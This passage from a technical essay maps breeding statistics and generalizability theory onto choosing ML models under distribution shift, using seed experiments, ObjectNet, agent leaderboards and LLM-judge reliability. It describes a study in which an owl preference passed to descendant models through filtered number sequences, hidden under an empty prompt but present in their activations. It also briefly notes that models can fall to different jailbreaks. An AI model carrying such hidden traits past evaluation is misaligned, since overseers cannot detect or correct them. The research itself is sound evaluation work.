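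For the 50 ResNet-50 models that D'Amour and colleagues trained, the correlation between ordinary accuracy and ObjectNet accuracy was 0.22, and the standard deviation on ObjectNet was 0.2 points. Choosing the best of the 50 on ordinary photographs should therefore gain 2.25 × 0.22 × 0.2, or about 0.1 points, on an average accuracy of 25.9%. The confidence interval for the correlation puts the gain between −0.03 and 0.21 points. (The 0.22 is a rank correlation, so all these figures are approximate.)

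Jordan's 1,000 fine-tuned copies of BERT-base provide a direct test. The 15% of seeds with the best validation scores scored only 0.09 points above average on the test set, although both sets came from the same distribution. The formula predicts a gain of just 0.04 points, using a selection intensity of 1.55 for the top 15%, a true standard deviation of 0.21 points, and a reliability of about 0.02, which is so low because the validation set had only 407 examples. The average test score of 150 models has a standard error of about 0.07 points, so Jordan's result is compatible with this prediction and with no gain. For BERT-large, whose seeds truly differ, Jordan supports training several models and keeping the best.

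The winner's validation score will overstate the gain. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) finds that reporting the best of 10 seeds inflates a model's score by an average of 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1, and reporting the best of 100 inflates it by 0.026. The selection intensities for 10 and 100 candidates are 1.54 and 2.51, and dividing each inflation by its intensity gives 0.010 both times. Selection on pure noise should produce this pattern, because the reported score rises in proportion to the selection intensity while the model gets no better.

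A larger validation set can help a lot when the candidates really differ in performance. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) describes a program that chose among instructions for a language model on a question-sorting task. The chosen instructions improved accuracy on new questions by 5.8 points when the program used 16 validation examples, and by 11.4 points when it used a larger set with almost the same candidates.

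Even a fairly strong correlation doesn't guarantee a good choice from one set of models. *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal* (2026) compares ways of choosing models that predict how well the body absorbs a drug. In one condition, validation scores had a correlation of 0.51 with later performance, but the models chosen by those scores had an average error of 0.451, slightly worse than the 0.448 for models chosen at random. In two other conditions with similar correlations, choosing by validation score did beat choosing at random. The formula gives an average over many sets of models, and the top-scoring model in any one set can perform badly.

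### How many target labels are enough?

Instead of relying on ordinary photographs, an engineer could label some photographs from the new environment and choose the model that does best on them. The expected gain is

i × √reliability × true standard deviation

where the reliability is that of the small target sample. The number of labels needed to beat the 0.1-point gain from ordinary photographs depends on how much of the 0.2-point spread on ObjectNet is real.

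Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, count 18,574 ObjectNet photographs in categories shared with ImageNet. If D'Amour and colleagues used all of these, and half of the measured variance is real, the true variance and the noise variance are each 0.02 squared points. A sample of 2,000 photographs would have about nine times as much noise variance, 0.186, and a reliability of 0.02/0.206, or 0.10. Choosing the best of 50 models would then gain 2.25 × √0.10 × 0.14, which is again 0.1 points.

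| Real share of the ObjectNet variance | Labels needed to match ordinary photographs | Gain with unlimited labels (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 300 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 2,000 | 0.32 |
| 0.4 | 3,800 | 0.28 |

The first row corresponds to the true standard deviation that Jordan found for ResNet-18. The last row is probably closer for ResNet-50. The permutation test on these 50 models gave p = 0.002. For 50 normally distributed scores, that corresponds to a measured variance about 1.7 times what noise alone would produce, so real differences between the models account for about 0.4 of the measured variance.

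The standard error of a single model's accuracy overstates the noise in the ranking. On all 18,574 photographs it is 0.32 points, more than the entire spread of the 50 scores. It includes variation from photographs that are easy or hard for every model, which affects all the scores equally and doesn't change the ranking. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) finds the same problem in automated searches for models, where candidates scored on the same examples share much of their noise, so a single model's standard error has the wrong scale.

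Labeling thousands of photographs to gain a tenth of a point is rarely worthwhile. Even with unlimited labels, choosing the best of 50 ResNet-50 models would gain less than half a point on ObjectNet, while the larger BiT network scores 26 points higher.

Pixelated photographs are a much better case for selection, because the standard deviation between models is 2.4 points. Testing all 50 models on just 100 pixelated photographs and choosing the best should gain about 2.8 points, even if the noise is as large as a single model's standard error. An engineer can pixelate photographs that already have labels, so the test needs no new labels.

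Where new labels are necessary, choosing carefully which examples to label may reduce the number required. Labeling an example doesn't help compare the candidate models if they all give the same answer on it. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) presents a method, CODA, that uses agreement among the candidates to estimate which labels would be most informative for finding the best one. The researchers built 26 model-selection tasks to test it.

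### Ranking agents by predictive validity

Leaderboards usually rank AI agents (language models that plan and use software tools) by average benchmark score. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) proposes ranking them instead by predictive validity, which it defines as the correlation between ranks on the benchmark and ranks on new tasks.

Patel and colleagues' main evidence comes from a competition for agents that help maintain industrial equipment. In the planning track, the public and hidden rankings of 20 teams had a correlation of 0.69. In the execution track, with 13 teams, the correlation was −0.13, with a confidence interval from −0.64 to 0.45. If the same formula applies, choosing the public leader in planning would capture about 69% of the gain available from choosing the hidden leader. The execution result is too uncertain to support such an estimate,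 and they treat it as only suggestive. The 20 teams in the planning track had only eight distinct public scores, so ties limited how finely anyone could select among them.

The correlation is useful for judging a benchmark, but it describes a whole set of agents and can't place one above another. For that, Patel and colleagues propose a score for each agent:

α × average benchmark score − β × standard deviation of its rank across new tests − γ × spread of its scores on individual tasks

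They haven't yet chosen the weights α, β and γ or tested the score. They plan to set the weights so that the ranking best predicts ranks on harder shifts.

The second term does not penalize an agent that ranks fourth on every new test, but it does penalize one that ranks first, second and third, even though that agent does better every time. It also penalizes an agent that moves up on new tasks as much as one that moves down by the same amount. An engineer who has enough results from new tests to calculate the penalty could instead choose the agent that did best on the tests most like its intended use.

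Patel and colleagues specify what would count against their position. For example, they expect benchmark and out-of-distribution ranks to correlate below 0.85 on at least two of three kinds of shift, and one of the top three agents to fall out of the top five in at least 10% of trials. These would be useful checks on any leaderboard, whether or not the proposed score works.

### Ranking models without target labels

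Some methods are meant to rank models on new data without labeling any of it. One uses labeled ordinary data to set a confidence threshold for each model, chosen so that the share of predictions above it equals the model's accuracy. The share above the same threshold on the new data then estimates the model's accuracy there. Another method measures how often each model agrees with the others.

Yu and colleagues tested ten such methods with 1,444 models and 29 shifted datasets. The table gives the rank correlation between estimated and true performance for these two methods on four of the datasets.

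| Dataset | Confidence threshold | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with artificial damage | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| ObjectNet | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Tumor slides, new hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 |
| Chest X-rays, worst-affected group | 0.05 | −0.53 |

Both methods do well on artificial damage and badly on the medical datasets. Yu and colleagues suggest that when a model relies on a misleading association, the methods fail because the model is overconfident. For example, models trained on a collection of celebrity faces learn that blond people are usually women, and confidently label blond men as not blond. If most of the candidate models share such a shortcut, they will also agree with one another while being wrong, so the methods tend to fail when an engineer most needs a warning.

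The ObjectNet result also comes from 109 networks of different designs, and the correlation would be much weaker among seeds of a single design. If the 109 accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points, compared with 0.2 for the ResNet-50 seeds, the restricted-range formula reduces a correlation of 0.97 to about 0.08. Choosing the best of 50 seeds by agreement would then gain about 0.04 points, less than choosing by ordinary accuracy.

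Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, found a similar effect of range on a different problem. They ranked environments for a given model, which can show where to use it but not which model to use. To do this, they used a second model to predict the first one's mistakes. The accuracy of offensive-tweet classifiers had a standard deviation of 2.8 points across 15 cities, and the best error predictor achieved an average rank correlation of 0.64. For product reviews in 15 categories, the standard deviation was only 1.5 points and the best average correlation was 0.39. The correlations rose when the researchers artificially widened the differences in accuracy.

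### Selecting a model or changing its training

Selection can only choose among models that already exist. Engineers can also use information about the new environment during training, so that the pipeline is less likely to produce models that fail there. D'Amour and colleagues call for flexible ways to do this that suit each application.

The toy models that divide their weight between x₁ and x₂ illustrate the difference. Suppose an engineer has three of them, with weights on x₁ of a = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and obtains one labeled example in which x₂ has drifted by 2 units and x₁ is still correct. If the engineer uses the example to choose among the three models, the best is a = 0.9, with a squared error of 0.04. If the engineer instead adds the example to the training data, only a = 1 fits all the data, and the error falls to zero.

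Recent methods apply this idea to real data. In *Regularized Transport Weights*, Guo, Sinha and colleagues (2026) choose a few target examples to label, and they reweight the old training data so that the combined set resembles the target. The resulting classifier was significantly more accurate than one trained on the old data alone. In *Active Learning of Robust Models*, Kirsch (2026) chooses which training examples to label so that a model performs well across groups within the data, and reports improved accuracy across those groups.

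According to *Learning the Pareto Frontier of Predictive Models under Distribution Shift* (2026), a fine-tuned model can overfit a small target sample, and no single candidate is always best under a shift. Its proposed method combines the candidates, using the target labels to learn how much to rely on each. Combining models can also help without a shift. When Jordan trained networks on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation (random changes to the training pictures), single networks averaged about 87.5% accuracy, while the combined predictions of a large group reached 91.2%.

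Training can also narrow the differences between seeds. In another set of runs, Jordan reached the same average accuracy of about 87.5% by keeping the augmentation and removing 80% of the training pictures. The variance between those runs was 3.5 times smaller. Accuracy was measured on ordinary test data, so the result doesn't establish that augmentation would also make the models more alike after a shift.

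New training data rule out only the models that fit them badly. In the toy case, the example with a drift in x₂ makes the model rely entirely on x₁. If x₁ later drifts by 2 units, the squared error will be 4, compared with 3.24 for the model that selection would have produced. The engineer needs an example of each kind of drift that is likely to occur, and if drifts in x₁ and x₂ are both common, no value of a will remove the error completely.

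## Checking where the genetic assumptions fail for trained models

Breeders' formulas describe organisms that grow up in an environment and pass genes to their offspring. A trained model has usually finished learning before anyone tests it, and engineers reproduce it by copying a file. Only some of these differences limit what engineers can conclude from the measures.

### Plasticity and fixed weights

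Nitrogen changes a wheat plant as it grows, but testing a trained classifier on blurred photographs doesn't change its weights. The classifier's reaction norm therefore describes the same trained model under several conditions. It doesn't show how the model would perform if engineers trained it further on blurred photographs.

Plasticity is an organism's capacity to change in response to its environment. *Plasticity as a developing trait* distinguishes developmental plasticity, which is durable and sometimes irreversible, from contextual plasticity, which is brief and easy to reverse. A language model's response to its prompt resembles contextual plasticity, since instructions or examples can change its answers without changing its weights. Fine-tuning is closer to developmental plasticity because it changes the weights and the changes persist. But an engineer can restore the saved weights,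 while many biologists regard developmental changes as essentially irreversible, according to *Phenotypic Switching Resulting From Developmental Plasticity*.

Fine-tuning also lets engineers copy the design of a field trial. They can take several pretrained models and fine-tune copies of each in every environment, with a different seed for each copy. Each pretrained model then corresponds to a wheat line, and its fine-tuned copies correspond to replicate plants.

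Models may rank differently before and after such training. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) compares language models on two sets of math problems, GSM8K and MathQA. The models' rankings on the two sets differed at first, but became more similar when the researchers gave each model some reinforcement learning on the task before scoring it. Some of the original rank reversals were therefore probably due to how familiar each model was with the type of question. A company that plans to fine-tune its model should measure reaction norms after fine-tuning, and one that will use the model unchanged should measure them without it.

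Training can also determine how a model later responds to prompts. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to prefer owls. They had these copies write number sequences, kept only the numbers, and trained fresh copies of the original model on them. They repeated this process for ten generations, always with the same default system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation). When asked to choose an animal, the tenth generation mentioned owls in 38 of 180 answers with that system prompt and in none of 180 with an empty one.

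But the preference remained. With the empty prompt, the models' internal activity differed from the original model's in the same direction as the teachers' did. An engineer who tested the models only with an empty prompt would have missed the trait.

### Exact copies and changed descendants

In animals and plants that reproduce sexually, offspring receive a new mixture of their parents' genes. The genetic correlation helps breeders predict those offspring because it concerns the gene effects that parents pass on. An exact copy of a model keeps all of the original's advantages, including any that depend on a particular combination of weights. The correlation between models' performance in two environments therefore resembles a correlation measured across clones. Wheat lines and Falconer's inbred tobacco lines are also nearly clones. The difference from sexual reproduction doesn't matter if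 an engineer plans to choose one model and deploy copies of it.

But selection works only once if the chosen model is copied exactly. If an engineer chooses the best of 50 models and copies it 50 times, the new set has no variance, so a second round of selection gains nothing. Hintze (2026) likewise argues in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that language models that copy their own weights can multiply but can't evolve. Falconer could select mice for 13 generations because the mice within each generation varied.

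Engineers produce altered descendants of a model by fine-tuning it, merging it with others or training a new model on its output. To predict how these descendants will perform, engineers need to know how much of a parent's advantage they keep.

Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, tried to predict models' benchmark scores from those of their parents and other close relatives. Among models derived from Qwen 2.5-7B, a model's score correlated with the average score of its relatives at 0.61 on MuSR, a test of multistep reasoning, but at only 0.18 on IFEval, a test of following instructions. They conclude that fine-tuning and merging change instruction-following more than complex reasoning. But with only 18 test models, the 95% intervals overlap (about 0.20 to 0.84 for MuSR and −0.32 to 0.59 for IFEval). In a wider set with 200 test models, the correlations were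 0.38 for MuSR and 0.37 for IFEval.

Family ties clearly help predict a model's performance. Within the Qwen family, predictions that combined them with patterns in the models' answers had a correlation of 0.72 with actual performance across all six benchmarks. Predictions based on general features, such as a model's type and size, reached 0.46. There is weaker evidence that some abilities pass to descendants more reliably than others.

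In a more direct case, Hintze trained a child of a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, on text the parent had written. The child kept 78% of its parent's margin on SciQ, a set of science questions, but only 12% on WinoGrande and none on ARC-challenge. A breeder would need a separate estimate of inheritance for each trait, and the estimates could change with the training method.

Two parent models that show a trait equally strongly can also differ greatly in how well they pass it on to their descendants. Vo and colleagues trained eight owl-preferring teachers that differed only in their seed, and all eight mentioned owls in every answer. Yet the share of their number sequences that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. One teacher produced so little usable training data that its descendants did not acquire the preference.

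Descendants can also change in a consistent direction, which can make siblings more alike than parent and child. Suppose each child of a model has an 80% chance of keeping its parent's license and otherwise switches to a license that no other child has. Parent and child will match 80% of the time, and two siblings 64%. But if 80% of children switch to the same new license and the rest keep the old one, parent and child will match 20% of the time, and two siblings 68%.

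Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, found the second pattern, siblings more alike than parents and children, in the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. They compared descriptions of the models, such as license, language and task, which shared templates can make more alike, so the result is not evidence about inherited ability. The same caution applies to the finding in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) that child models keep an average of 98.2% of their parents' configuration keys, the names of their technical settings. If performance also shifts in a common direction, all the descendants could improve or get worse together, and the parents' ranking would not show it.

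An experiment modeled on breeding doesn't necessarily measure heritability. In *Machine Zygote*, Saad Saoud (2026) crossed four simulated agents in every combination and tested 640 offspring before they had learned anything. The choice of parents, including interactions between them, accounted for 36–53% of the modeled variance in five traits. Saad Saoud declines to call this share narrow-sense heritability because the four founders were not a sample from a breeding population and the effects of the two parents did not simply add up.

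### When every model fails together

A correlation of 1 between two environments means that the models keep the same order and relative spacing, but they may all have stopped working. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of four imaginary models that decide whether a scan shows a disease. At each hospital, half the scans show the disease.

| Model | Ordinary test | North hospital | South hospital |
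|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94 | 54 | 88 |
| B | 93 | 53 | 89 |
| C | 92 | 52 | 90 |
| D | 91 | 51 | 91 |

At North hospital, every model is barely better than a coin toss, even though the result is perfect by the genetic measures, with a correlation of 1 and zero interaction variance between North and the ordinary test. At South hospital, the correlation with the ordinary test is −1, so the ranking reverses completely. An engineer who chose A because of its score on the ordinary test would still get 88% accuracy there, only 3 points below the best model.

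The correlation doesn't detect the collapse at North hospital because its formula subtracts the average score in each environment, so lowering every model's score there by 40 points leaves the correlation unchanged. A breeder who has to recommend some variety can often rely on relative merit, but a hospital can reject every model, so it also needs to know how well each one performs in absolute terms.

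A report of a correlation should therefore include the average and lowest scores in each environment, as well as the standard deviations. If the users know the minimum accuracy they can accept, the engineer should also report how many models reach it. In this example, with a minimum of 85%, none of the four models would qualify at North hospital and all four would at South.

### A different weak point for every network

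An engineer who reports all these figures still has to decide which environments to test. D'Amour and colleagues' simple network, in which only the last layer learns, shows why a fixed list may not be enough. Its prediction is

f(x) = θ · σ(Wx)

where x is the input, W contains the fixed random weights of the first layer, σ is a simple nonlinear function, and θ contains the weights that training adjusts. The correct answer is a weighted sum of the input's features. D'Amour and colleagues derive formulas for the limit in which the number of features, training examples and random units all grow large in fixed proportions.

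In this limit, two networks with different random weights have essentially the same error on ordinary data but make different mistakes. Over a wide range of network sizes, the average squared difference between their predictions is close to twice the error of either one, as it would be if their mistakes were uncorrelated.

Each network has also learned to respond to a combination of features that has nothing to do with the correct answer. Write v for the strength and direction of this irrelevant response. Now shift every test input by a distance Δ in a direction u that leaves the correct answer unchanged. The squared error rises by

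Δ² × (v · u)²

The product v · u is largest when the shift points in the same direction as v, the network's irrelevant response. Suppose the ordinary error is 1, v has length 1 and Δ² is 2. A shift in the direction of v adds 2 to the network's error, tripling it. If another network's v also has length 1 but a cosine of only 0.1 with the shift, its error rises by 2 × 0.1² = 0.02, or 2%.

D'Amour and colleagues found this pattern both in their formulas and in simulated networks with 80 input features. The shift, though small compared with the inputs, roughly tripled the targeted network's error but barely changed that of an independent network.

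Suppose an engineer builds a standard set of tests from shifts that exposed weaknesses in earlier networks. A new network initialized with fresh random weights could pass them all and still be weak in a direction they don't cover, so passing doesn't guarantee that a new model is robust. The earlier finding that identically trained language models can be vulnerable to different jailbreaks suggests that something similar happens in practice.

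The result doesn't imply that such failures will be common. D'Amour and colleagues built the shift using full knowledge of the network's weights, whereas natural shifts aren't designed to target a particular model. In the example with 80 features, a random shift of the same size that leaves the correct answer unchanged would add only 2/79 (about 2.5%) to the error on average. The analysis also covers a very simple network on a simple task, and part of the derivation is only a sketch. The result does support searching for each new model's own weak points, for example with an attack that adapts to the model, in addition to running a standard set of tests.

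### Generalizability theory

Education researchers face a problem similar to the breeders', because a student's mark depends on the student, the task and the grader. Generalizability theory splits the variance in marks into the parts due to each of these and to their interactions, and researchers now apply it to language models.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analyzed 350,000 scores that language models, acting as judges, gave to the answers of other models. Let S be the variance between the models under test, I the variance from models doing unusually well or badly on particular questions, J the variance from judges favoring particular models, and E the remaining variation. With n questions, m judges and one score from each judge on each question, the generalizability coefficient is

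S / (S + I/n + J/m + E/(n × m))

This has the same form as the heritability formula for the Indiana wheat trials, G / (G + L/2 + E/8).

The formula also shows why adding questions may not help. With one judge and unlimited questions, it reaches a ceiling of S / (S + J). This is Yamada's formula for the genetic correlation, with judges in place of environments. If the models' scores vary by the same amount under each judge, it gives the average true correlation between two judges' scores. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, Anand estimates the ceiling at 0.60 for a panel of nine judges that included a deliberately weak one, and 0.80 for six current judges. When judges instead chose the better of two answers, the ceiling rose to 0.99, although the answer they saw first won 8.6 percentage points more often.

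*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) uses the complement of the same ratio. It divides the variance that depends on the measuring instrument by the sum of the instrument-dependent and instrument-independent variances. A value near 1 means that a measured preference is specific to a particular pairing of model and instrument. If the instruments produce equal spread, this ratio is 1 minus the correlation.

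*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested the safety of five models on four benchmarks, each with four kinds of scaffold (the software that organizes a model's work). The interaction between model and benchmark accounted for about 59% of the random variance. The generalizability coefficient was 0.25, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.88. With only five models, this estimate was too imprecise to establish whether a safety ranking would hold on other benchmarks and scaffolds.

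Generalizability theory has a second measure, the dependability coefficient, for cases where the level of the scores matters. The generalizability coefficient suits rankings, while the dependability coefficient also counts differences that raise or lower every score together (Kishore, 2026, *How many prompts, models, and runs?*). For the four imaginary models on the ordinary test and at North hospital, the variance between models is 1.67 and the variance between the two average scores is 800. The generalizability coefficient is therefore 1, but the dependability coefficient is 1.67/801.67, or 0.002.

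So the dependability coefficient detects the collapse, but it doesn't measure robustness either. All four models average 91 across the ordinary test and South hospital, so both coefficients are zero even though no model scores below 88. Engineers still have to report each model's scores.

Agreement can also come from a shared flaw. In a simulation, Kishore made three AI graders reward long answers more than human graders did. Averaged over the three graders and four versions of the instructions, the AI grades had a generalizability coefficient of 0.93, because the formula counted the effect of their shared bias toward length as a true difference between answers. The bias showed up only when the AI grades were compared with human grades. A high correlation between two stress tests could likewise mean that both reward the same shortcut.

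### What the genetic vocabulary adds

Much of the statistical content of the genetic measures is therefore available under other names. The table shows the closest matches.

| Task | Quantitative genetics | Generalizability theory |
|---|---|---|
| Find how much of a measured difference is real | Heritability | Generalizability coefficient |
| Check whether differences depend on conditions | Genotype-by-environment interaction | Interaction between model and test condition |
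| Compare merit under two conditions | Genetic correlation | Correlation from the multivariate version |
| Follow performance along a gradient | Reaction norm | No standard equivalent |
| Predict how much of a gain carries over | Falconer's ratio | No standard equivalent |

Multivariate generalizability theory estimates a separate set of variances for each type of task, along with the covariances between them, so the cross-environment correlation is not unique to genetics. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) uses this method for two types of writing task.

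The best argument for borrowing from genetics is that breeders have worked out how to use the correlation to plan selection. Generalizability theory is mainly a tool for planning measurements, such as deciding how many questions or judges to use. A statistician could derive Falconer's ratio from its multivariate version, but breeders have tested the ratio in experiments and know some of the ways it fails.

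Genetics can also suggest explanations that engineers might not consider. In *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*, Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024) repeatedly fine-tuned an image generator on its own pictures, which became unrecognizable after several rounds. Earlier theories mostly explained such collapse as a loss of variety. Yoon and colleagues treated the amount of fine detail in a picture as an inherited trait and assumed that each round discarded some of the extreme pictures. Their model predicts that the average amount of detail will drift steadily while its variance stabilizes, and with suitable selection rules it matched the measured changes. Here the individuals are pictures, and each generation actually descends from the one before.

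The main objection is that genetic terms imply things that are usually false of trained models. "Heritability" suggests that a model's advantage will pass to its descendants, but when calculated across 50 seeds of one pipeline, it only measures how reliably a test distinguishes the resulting models. "Genotype" suggests a set of instructions distinct from the finished organism, but engineers copy and test the same thing, the model's weights. Laufer and colleagues treat a model's descriptive tags as its DNA, although people can change a tag without changing the model.

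A new vocabulary also creates a practical problem, because engineers who read "genotype-by-environment interaction" may not realize that it is the interaction between model and test condition in an ordinary analysis of variance. They may then overlook existing software and advice, or mistake a familiar result for a new one.

The objections are strongest for "heritability" and "genotype", which are less clear than "reliability" and "trained model". "Reaction norm" is more useful because it is a short name for a curve that engineers often reduce to a single average, and it doesn't imply inheritance. Researchers should keep "heritability" for studies that measure how differences between parents reappear in their descendants, such as a comparison of several teacher models and the models trained on their output.
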